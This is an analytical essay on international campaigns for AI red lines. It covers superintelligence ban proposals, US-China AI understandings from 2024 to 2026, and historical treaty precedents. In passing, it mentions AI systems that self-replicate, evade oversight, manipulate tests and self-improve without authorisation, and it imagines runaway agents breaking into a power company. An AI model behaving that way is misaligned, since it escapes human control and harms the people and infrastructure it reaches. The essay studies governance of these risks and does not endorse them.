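Definitions of superintelligence differ. The Statement's introduction describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that beat every expert at law, medicine and programming but had poor judgement about which research to pursue would count as superintelligence under the Sanders bill but probably not under the Statement. It might not count under MIRI's definition either, unless it could also destroy humanity. MIRI's limits on computing power avoid this argument, but they are proxies, and the best limits change as methods improve.

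Enforcing a ban would need intrusive powers. MIRI's treaty would require governments to find privately owned chips, inspect data centres and question researchers, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever built a superintelligence that obeyed them could rule without opposition, and between one and ten people might control it.

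This reply works for readers who think somebody might succeed in controlling superintelligence. It works less well alongside the book's argument, because if nobody can control such a system, nobody can use it to rule. A person who thinks both are possible can consistently fear an uncontrollable system and a ruler who controls one, but the two risks trade off, since raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other.

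A ban would also delay benefits. ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs, and that "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". Amodei, who takes those risks seriously, also opposes a general halt.

Suppose again that each year of delay would lead to 3 million more deaths, because advanced AI would eventually prevent 5% of all deaths. A 30-year ban would then lead to 90 million more. To save as many people on average, it would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 1.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is 10% could easily support the ban, but someone who thinks it is 0.5% would have to oppose it even if it worked perfectly. The ban would lead to fewer deaths if specialised AI, which MIRI's treaty allows, could produce many of the cures,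 and it would reduce the risk less if some country cheated.

ITIF also objects that China would not stop just because the United States did. MIRI largely agrees about the effect of stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up after around six months of an American pause. They propose including China and then everyone else. The Sanders bill would direct the new department to pursue international agreements, but its domestic pause would begin without one, which leaves it open to ITIF's objection.

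### Do the two camps want the same thing?

An international ban on superintelligence would itself be a red line, and Segerie treated it as one. The "more aggressive" examples he gave Habryka included a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. He took the prohibition from a letter published through the Vatican, and the wording is nearly the same as the Statement's.

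Many people also support both campaigns. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the Global Call, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office (2026) cited them as backers of the Statement in an earlier draft bill. Stuart Russell and Mary Robinson signed both texts. Organisations are harder to compare because the Statement mainly lists individuals, but PauseAI backed the Global Call even though it campaigns for a halt.

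For these people, the difference seems to be mostly tactical. They can ask governments for whatever a head of state will sign this year and still hope for a ban later. The proposals themselves, however, put the line in very different places:

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Effect on leading developers today | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement line in the Global Call's FAQ | Significant self-improvement without human authorisation | Probably small | Not specified |
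| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Depends on the definition | After scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Stops new frontier models | Perhaps after decades |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and six precursor traits | Stops much current work | Never, though the separate pause would end |
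| Casar's "skinny bill" | AI that builds better AI | Depends on the definition | Once people have "better control" |

Other signatories have different aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the Global Call while his company was working towards a fully automated AI researcher. A red line that made such research safer would suit him, but MIRI's treaty would end it. He and PauseAI can both support the Global Call only while its red lines remain unwritten. Its organisers could find out how much the two sides agree on by proposing a ban on AI self-improvement, even when humans authorise it, and seeing who would still sign.

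## Are minimal red lines the only agreement rival powers can reach?

The United States and China disagree about far more than Pachocki and PauseAI do, including censorship, privacy and the future of Taiwan, and their armed forces plan for a possible war with each other. Proponents of red lines see this as a reason to ask for very little. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war or an AI system to escape onto the internet, so the two could agree to prevent those disasters while still disagreeing about everything else.

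In this argument, red lines are a lowest common denominator, the terms left after each government has crossed out everything it can't accept. When critics ask for something more ambitious, proponents often add that nothing else is possible. American and Chinese talks since 2024 give some support to the claim that rivals can agree on a minimum, but much less to the claim that they can't agree on anything else.

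### Agreement without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, makes a careful version of the argument in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She doesn't expect the two governments to agree soon on surveillance, military use or the values that AI should serve. "They need agreement on catastrophe," she writes. She means losing control of systems that can replicate on their own, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight, or enable catastrophic biological or cyber harm.

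Wagman thinks it may be too late to intervene once a model can do these things. She wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs, and on which steps in AI development must slow or pause when those signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards are improving. Possible signs include rapid growth in the AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. She considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit.

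Neither side would have to believe the other's promises. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and requires only that cheating be detectable and its consequences severe enough to make compliance the rational choice, which is the deterrence condition dF > G.

Wagman has seen something similar work. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force can't fine anyone, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then become more cautious about dealing with them. In June 2000 it listed Israel, whose parliament passed a law against money laundering that August. Israel came off the list in 2002, and Wagman later led its anti-money-laundering authority.

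That kind of pressure would probably work less well on the two countries that matter most for AI. In 2016 the task force's assessors found serious gaps in American rules for identifying companies' real owners, but the United States stayed off the lists. Banks can stop doing business with a small country much more easily than they can stop using the dollar.

The brakes would also be harder to negotiate than the list of catastrophes. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and is the first to show an agreed warning sign, which triggers a six-month pause. If only the country that showed the sign has to pause, the American lead shrinks to two months. If both have to pause, China stays eight months behind for an extra six months. The United States would therefore prefer that both countries pause, and China would prefer that only the United States does.

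Wagman is therefore proposing much more than a ban on a few disasters. The proposal could take effect immediately, since China could reasonably argue that the recent gains by OpenAI's agents count as rapid growth in automated research.

### What two selfish states would sign

An example shows why rivals might accept some prohibitions and refuse others. State A leads in AI, and State B runs a large surveillance network. The invented numbers below are each government's net gain from an agreement that both sides keep, compared with no agreement.

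| Proposal | State A | State B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI control of nuclear launch | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| No unauthorised self-replication | +4 | +3 | +7 |
| No mass surveillance | +3 | −4 | −1 |
| A cap on frontier training | +6 | −2 | +4 |

If two rival governments each sign only what benefits them, they will agree to red lines on nuclear launch and self-replication and reject the rest. Proponents predict roughly this outcome.

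State A could still get its cap on training by paying for it. If it offered B tariff cuts worth 4, each side would end up 2 better off, and any payment between 2 and 6 would leave both better off. No payment could rescue the surveillance ban, because A would pay at most 3 and B would want at least 4. (The table leaves out the people B watches.)

The numbers show which agreements the two states would sign, but the states might not keep all of them. As in the prisoner's dilemma, State B might sign the ban on self-replication because it prefers a world without such systems, then secretly build one because it would rather be the only country that has one.

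### Do countries keep only the easy promises?

The most serious objection to the lowest-common-denominator argument is that high compliance often means only that a treaty required little. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this point in 1996 in reply to Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that countries keep most of their treaties most of the time, with very little enforcement. The Chayeses thought breaches usually came from unclear wording or a lack of resources rather than deliberate cheating, so they saw little use in punishing violators.

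Countries may comply with a treaty simply because it requires little change, just as cyclists would obey a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Downs and his co-authors proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves countries away from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually need stronger enforcement because each party has more to gain by cheating. A long history of countries keeping shallow promises therefore doesn't show that they would keep deep ones.

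The gains of +5 from the nuclear ban in the table above make sense only if at least one of the two states might otherwise let a machine launch its missiles. If neither ever would, the ban prevents nothing and only reassures each side about the other. Governments will tend to agree most readily to ban things they would never do anyway, so their agreement is weak evidence that a ban matters.

Proponents reasonably answer that a shallow promise can become deep later. Faster missiles would leave a president less time to respond, and a general might then make a serious case for letting software do it. Keeping the promise would then require restraint that it didn't require when the leaders made it. Couples sign prenuptial agreements for much the same reason, since the terms are easier to settle when nobody expects to need them. But courts enforce prenuptial agreements, and Downs and his co-authors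 would ask who will enforce a promise made to a rival power.

### What the two governments say they agreed

Since 2024 American and Chinese leaders have reached three understandings on AI. The governments' own accounts of them differ more each time.

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use them | The same, in almost the same words |
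| AI incidents, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in major military decisions | Xi said that AI must always remain under human control |

#### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, but the leaders did not sign a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's launch systems to check compliance.

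The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because it had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence is weaker because it covers only the decision. An AI warning system that mistakenly reported incoming missiles could start a war even if a human made the decision. The Lima sentence would allow AI to replace an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged in 1983 that a Soviet system's report of five American missiles was a false alarm.

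China conceded slightly more, though only diplomatically. It had suspended arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so agreeing to any statement about nuclear weapons four months later was a modest change. No public evidence shows that China had planned to let AI launch its missiles. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, the understanding is shallow, but it is the clearest red line the two countries share.

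#### A channel for AI incidents

The next understanding took longer. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted that it would be the first between the two countries under the Trump administration. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found the promise of the new channels uncertain.

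Xi visited Washington in September, and both governments then announced that they had established the dialogue and would add a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

The two written accounts match closely. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The American version, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), uses the same phrase with "SI" in place of "AI". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House also announced that both leaders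 had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry called it AI throughout. (It listed the agreement seventh of eight, just before the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.)

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This vagueness makes the arrangement impossible to verify, since a government that kept quiet about an accident could always say it wasn't serious.

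Concessions are also hard to find. Each side may lose a little secrecy if it uses the channel honestly, but neither agreed to build or deploy anything differently. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported from the same summit that Xi had urged safeguards and Trump had resisted curbs. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

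A hotline is a shallow agreement, but it can help without either side giving anything up, provided that both want to avoid a misunderstanding. If runaway agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know at once whether it was under attack, and Washington would want to explain that it was not. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

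A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call.

#### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what this meant.

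On CNBC the next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions" and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

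These are different rules. American warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980, and it can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. A rule about *any* military decision would forbid that, while a rule only about *launching* a major operation would allow it. The second rule would also allow drones to pick their own targets once a general had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account doesn't settle which rule Bessent meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement on military decisions. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) describes the leaders' approaches to AI governance as contrasting.

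Xinhua may have left out a real agreement, or Bessent may have presented a polite exchange as one. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. If there is an agreement, nobody can verify compliance without knowing its wording.

Neither country appears to have given anything up in Shenzhen either. Pentagon policy already required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and China had called for AI to remain under human control at the UN. Bessent tried to reassure viewers by saying that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He was probably right, and an agreement that doesn't affect competition is shallow.

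### The chip rule

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The limits took effect on 19 November, the day the leaders met, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The chip rule will probably do more to restrain Chinese AI than everything the two governments have agreed since 2024. It is written down, and companies that break it face penalties. But the United States imposed it on China, so it isn't cooperation, and it doesn't restrain American developers.

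*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big unresolved disputes, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the two countries' fragile détente. A Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington wants both countries to accept guardrails while it keeps the chips for itself. In September, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this will not trade away its lead for any ordinary concession. However, Bessent was speaking two weeks before a summit and had reasons to sound tough.

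Proponents can draw some encouragement from the same events, because a very small agreement can survive a quarrel that would destroy a larger one. Xi received Trump warmly three days after the announcement and still called for cooperation on AI safety. If the leaders had tried to negotiate a cap on training that week, the chip rule might well have ended the talks.

### Is nothing else possible?

Rival governments have agreed on less than proponents hoped. The Lima understanding names a prohibited outcome fairly clearly, but the incident channel prohibits nothing, and nobody has defined the Shenzhen guardrails. Rivals seem to find it easier to agree to talk than to settle on a red line.

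Rival powers can also reach agreements that require concessions. In the same months, Trump and Xi agreed to pursue tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, though they haven't finished the deal, and their police forces worked together on drug cases. Each government makes concessions to get something it wants, not to avert a shared catastrophe. The claim that rivals can agree only on minimal red lines is therefore wrong as a general rule, and it needs separate evidence for AI.

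#### Coalitions without the great powers

Other countries could agree on red lines first, without the United States and China, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. They wrote the Ottawa treaty of 1997 outside the usual UN disarmament talks, so no great power could block it. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty reduced the use and trade of mines well beyond its members. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave it, because they feared Russia, which had never joined.

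Such a coalition would have a harder time with AI. Almost any army can lay mines, so a promise from Belgium or Mozambique was worth having. Very few countries can train a frontier model, and most of the leading models come from the two countries that would be absent. The 21 countries whose leaders want mandatory testing of frontier AI can't require it of developers in California or Hangzhou.

Middle powers have one advantage that the landmine campaigners lacked. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control much of the chip supply that frontier developers need, and together they could refuse to supply any data centre that didn't admit inspectors. So far, though, they have usually used this power because Washington persuaded them to use it against China. Using it against Washington would take a good deal of courage, because they rely on American protection.

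Coalitions also form around the great powers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China forged AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that this had frightened Washington into seeking the September talks on AI. They have an obvious motive for thinking so. But if they are even partly right, smaller countries can get a great power to negotiate by appearing ready to join its rival. The smaller countries could also end up split into two camps with incompatible rules.

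#### Companies and scientists

Companies can agree faster than governments, and they understand the technology better. American and Chinese developers signed the same commitments in Seoul in 2024. But a Chinese company would need Beijing's approval to let an American rival's auditors into its data centres, and an American company would need similar permission from Washington. Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, which suggests that permission would be hard to get. An agreement between companies also leaves out military laboratories. It could replace some national regulation, but it is a poor substitute for a deal between states.

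Technical cooperation looks more promising. In 1958, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. The Soviets donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, an American led the intensified campaign from 1966, and by 1980 the disease was gone. The two countries didn't have to forbid each other anything, and neither had to trust the other's intentions, because anyone could see whether people were still catching smallpox.

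Similar cooperation on AI may already have begun. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Better tests would help each country even if the other cheated, so such cooperation needs little enforcement. Scientists could also work together on the methods a serious red line would require for checking chips and data centres.

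AI safety research, however, is harder to separate from competition than a vaccine was. A test that shows how well a model can hack a power station also shows its owner how to improve the model. Methods for keeping a powerful model under control might encourage a government to build one sooner. The two countries could probably share ways of testing a model's safeguards without helping each other much, but sharing the most dangerous test questions would be riskier.

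#### Trading one issue for another

Negotiators can also combine proposals that would fail separately. In the two-state example, a package of all four agreements would give State A 18 and State B 2. Both would gain, so B might accept even the surveillance ban if the only alternative were no agreement.

State B would prefer to sign just the agreements on nuclear launch and self-replication, which give it 8. It could also doubt that A would walk away, since A would lose the 9 it gains from the same two agreements. A package that left out the surveillance ban would be easier to reach. It would give A 15 and B 6, so B would need only 2 more in compensation to match the 8 it gets from the first two agreements alone.

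Giving China chips in return for a cap on training would make the cap easier to break, although chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer. They may also be becoming less useful in bargaining. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence, while it tried to build up its own chip industry. Tariff cuts would be a safer offer, because they don't supply the computing power needed to train models.

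Linking an AI agreement to other issues also exposes it to disputes over those issues. In January 1980, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the SALT II arms treaty, and the Senate never approved it. An AI agreement made in exchange for tariff cuts could likewise collapse in a dispute over steel. The best remaining argument for a minimal deal is that it avoids this risk by keeping red lines separate from everything else.

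### Do small agreements lead to bigger ones?

Proponents often describe minimal red lines as a first step. Officials who have negotiated one agreement know each other and have a text to build on. Critics fear that leaders will celebrate the small agreement and lose interest in the larger one. Arms control offers an example of each outcome.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It was very limited, because countries could still make and stockpile the weapons, many reserved the right to retaliate with them, and there were no inspections. But later negotiators built on it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession of biological weapons and committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993, 68 years after the Protocol. It banned possession of chemical weapons and provided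 for inspections, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 turned out less well. President Kennedy wanted to end all nuclear tests, but the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections this would require. The Americans asked for seven a year and the Soviets offered three. They settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and kept testing underground. To win over his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

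The treaty was still worth having, because it sharply reduced the radioactive fallout that was getting into milk and children's teeth. But fallout had also made ordinary people care about testing, and once it declined, so did the pressure for a full ban. Governments didn't finish a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force.

Both the test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention contained a commitment to continue negotiating, so that commitment can't explain why negotiations on chemical weapons got further than those on nuclear weapons. A better explanation is that well-equipped armies had come to see little use for chemical weapons, since soldiers could wear protective suits and other weapons killed more effectively, while nuclear weapons kept their value. Countries moved to a deeper agreement when they had less to lose, much as Downs and his co-authors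 would expect.

AI is becoming more useful every year, so the test ban is probably the closer comparison. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions addresses the AI disaster voters can most easily picture. Once leaders have made that promise, they may feel less pressure to limit the race to build more capable models.

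## How much of what the campaign asked for by the end of 2026 has happened?

The Global Call's FAQ lists five steps that could lead to a first agreement by the end of 2026. By 5 December, governments had completed none of them.

| Step the campaign proposed | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willing countries promote red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Partial: the G7 took up children's safety |
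| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on red lines | A general report on AI, but apparently no such brief |
| States endorse first red lines at the India summit in February | No |
| The UN Global Dialogue in July produces a document defining red lines | A summary that doesn't list them among its areas of agreement |
| The General Assembly welcomes red lines, or willing states launch treaty talks | Neither so far |

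The FAQ presents these as complementary routes, so governments could have reached the goal without taking all of them. The letter asked for much more. It called for an operational agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, and nothing like that will exist by then.

### New Delhi and the three groups of governments

The India summit was the first real opportunity for states to do what the campaign hoped, which was to turn the promises companies had made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi, but it was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. The leading companies also made new promises about data on how people use AI and better testing in languages other than English. These promises are useful but don't prohibit anything. Global Partners Digital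 warned after the summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

The G7 did slightly better. France, which holds the presidency this year, named AI safety as a priority in February. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists G7 commitments to coordinate measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to make AI systems age-appropriate. The first overlaps with one of the FAQ's examples of a red line. The other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

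As of July, the campaign's account of its own progress listed no result in the G20 or BRICS. The United States chairs the G20 this year and will host the leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, so an endorsement of global AI rules there would be surprising. In July 2025, BRICS leaders called for AI governance under the UN, but that was two months before the Global Call launched.

### What Guterres said in Geneva, and what the co-chairs wrote

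The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The campaign wanted them to set out which red lines scientists agree on and how to verify them. Their first report was broader. According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, it warned that AI could do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious misuse. That warning doesn't specify what governments should ban. The panel's next annual report will feed into the second Global Dialogue, which the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists for 3–4 May 2027 in New York.

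The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, began well for the campaign. UN Secretary-General Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities in front of delegations from 163 countries (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He was using the campaign's term ten months after its launch.

But he spent only three sentences on red lines. He said that governments cannot bargain over human rights, that AI must not rob people of their dignity or deepen discrimination, and that people must make the high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He didn't mention self-replication or loss of control, which are among the dangers that most worry the campaign's scientists. He dealt with frontier AI under safety, where he asked for "common baselines" and common ways to verify risks.

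Two of his other proposals look more like the campaign's red lines, although he didn't call them that. One is a child safety pledge under which no company would let its AI generate sexual images of children. The other is a ban under international law on machines that choose and kill their targets without human control.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office, gives the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

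- AI has great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, so countries need investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to work on it together.

Capacity, one of Guterres's four priorities, takes up the first two areas. Safety appears mainly as the protection of children, and transparency, by which he meant disclosing AI's environmental footprint, has no area of its own. A duty to *consider* human rights has replaced red lines, which is a big change because a government can consider a right carefully and still override it.

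CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that civil society groups had asked for something stronger, the inclusion of red lines in the summary itself. At a follow-up meeting described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants named red lines among the commitments that people could advance before the 2027 Dialogue. So red lines are still under discussion in Geneva, but mostly among people who can't sign treaties.

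### The General Assembly votes on a different resolution

In late November, the General Assembly's Second Committee considered an AI resolution written by Russia. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports 42 abstentions and lists the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. It also says the whole Assembly will consider the text in December. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development, and it supports the scientific panel and the Dialogue, but neither article mentions red lines.

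The objections were mostly about process. The European Union complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Since 57 countries voted against a text that didn't ask any country to give anything up, a resolution with actual prohibitions could face strong opposition.

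The willing states haven't launched treaty talks either. The 21 leaders who want mandatory testing of frontier AI probably came closest this autumn, but calling for testing falls short of negotiating a list of prohibitions.

In the three months before 5 December, the organisers don't appear to have said publicly whether the deadline still stands or what would replace it. In late July their FAQ still described the Geneva Dialogue as an upcoming opportunity. Its answer on what had happened since the launch included Pope Francis among the leaders who had voiced support for binding guardrails, although he died five months before the launch.

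### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are a useful comparison because governments have discussed them for 13 years, armies already use weapons with a good deal of autonomy, and they too had a deadline. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Guterres wanted a legally binding instrument on them by 2026, a demand he repeated at the Security Council two days after the Global Call launched.

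For a while this looked possible. On 5 September 2026, after talks overseen by the Netherlands, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil, Ireland and Norway wanted treaty negotiations to begin in November. A philanthropic group that follows the talks named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents.

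The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to make the decision. Russia blocked the opening session over the EU's right to speak, and delegates spent the whole week in informal talks. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

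Talks that ran through the last night ended in an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, on how carefully the diplomats chose these words. They avoided "negotiate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. "By consensus" means that any single country can block the result. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the eventual rules could be binding or optional.

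Guterres asked for a finished treaty by 2026 but got a two-year discussion that may not produce one. He returned to the Security Council on 24 November and repeated his call to launch negotiations urgently, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### How long did earlier treaties take?

The FAQ cites a series of treaties to show that international red lines are possible, but doesn't mention how long the treaties took. The Mine Ban Treaty is the most encouraging case for a campaign led by civil society. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, and four years later Canada challenged other governments to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997, which they did.

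The Chemical Weapons Convention had no comparable founding campaign, so its starting date is debatable. A reasonable choice is 1968, when the disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical and biological weapons on its agenda.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| First organised push | October 1992 | 1968 |
| Governments begin dedicated work on a treaty | October 1996 | 1980 |
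| Opened for signature | December 1997 | January 1993 |
| From first push to dedicated work | 4 years | 12 years |
| From first push to signature | 5 years and 2 months | About 24 years |

The Global Call gave governments a little over 15 months to reach an agreement. Canada and its partners took roughly that long to conclude the landmine treaty, but they began after governments had decided to act, and the landmine campaign had already spent four years persuading them. To meet even the FAQ's modest goal of launching negotiations, the red lines campaign would have had to move about three times as fast as the landmine campaign.

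Countries would sign an AI treaty in November 2030 if it took as long as the one on mines, and around 2050 if the talks took as long as those on chemical weapons. The FAQ cites a median expert forecast of 2027 for self-replicating AI, from a Google DeepMind safety evaluation. The organisers therefore had good reason to want an agreement sooner than these precedents suggest they could get one.

### Why was the deadline missed?

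Slow diplomacy alone would have caused the campaign to miss this deadline, so the miss is very weak evidence about whether the campaign is promising. Suppose a promising campaign had a 5% chance of meeting such a deadline and a hopeless one had no chance. Someone who first thought this campaign was equally likely to be promising or hopeless should lower their estimate that it is promising from 50% to about 49%.

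What happened along the way is more informative. If diplomacy were merely slow, the campaign should have some intermediate results by now, as the landmine campaign did at the same age. In December 1993, 14 months after that campaign began, the General Assembly called without a vote for a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines. The United States, which had already stopped its own exports, had proposed it. The red lines campaign has no equivalent. (The comparison is a little harsh, since mines had been maiming people for decades and nobody needed a scientific panel to explain the danger.)

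Powerful states clearly did obstruct the talks on autonomous weapons, where the consensus rule let them. But obstruction doesn't explain the missing General Assembly resolution. No country has a veto in the Assembly, abstentions don't count, and Russia got its draft through the committee with the support of fewer than half of the UN's members. Any government that liked red lines could have introduced its own text, but none seems to have done so. Some may have chosen not to because they were afraid of annoying the United States, or thought a resolution would be pointless without US support.

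The charge that the campaign was purely symbolic is harder to assess. By July the organisers had engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, recognised red lines as an emerging idea, and Guterres adopted the term, though with a different meaning. These are signs of influence over how people talk, but the FAQ also cites some changes in practice. The international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons has begun listing ways that people could misuse AI to make them. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. But the FAQ doesn't credit the campaign with either, and this autumn's Shenzhen understanding and White House Accord also came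 about by other routes. A government proposal that cited the campaign as its reason would be much better evidence of practical effect.

The campaign's demand may have been premature, but the case of autonomous weapons suggests that ignorance isn't always the obstacle to agreement. In that case, 128 countries agreed on a definition in September and still couldn't agree to negotiate in November. Nobody can tell yet whether ignorance is the obstacle for self-replication and self-improvement. The campaign's workshops converged on six domains, but by July the campaign still hadn't endorsed any particular wording, so governments have had no text to reject.

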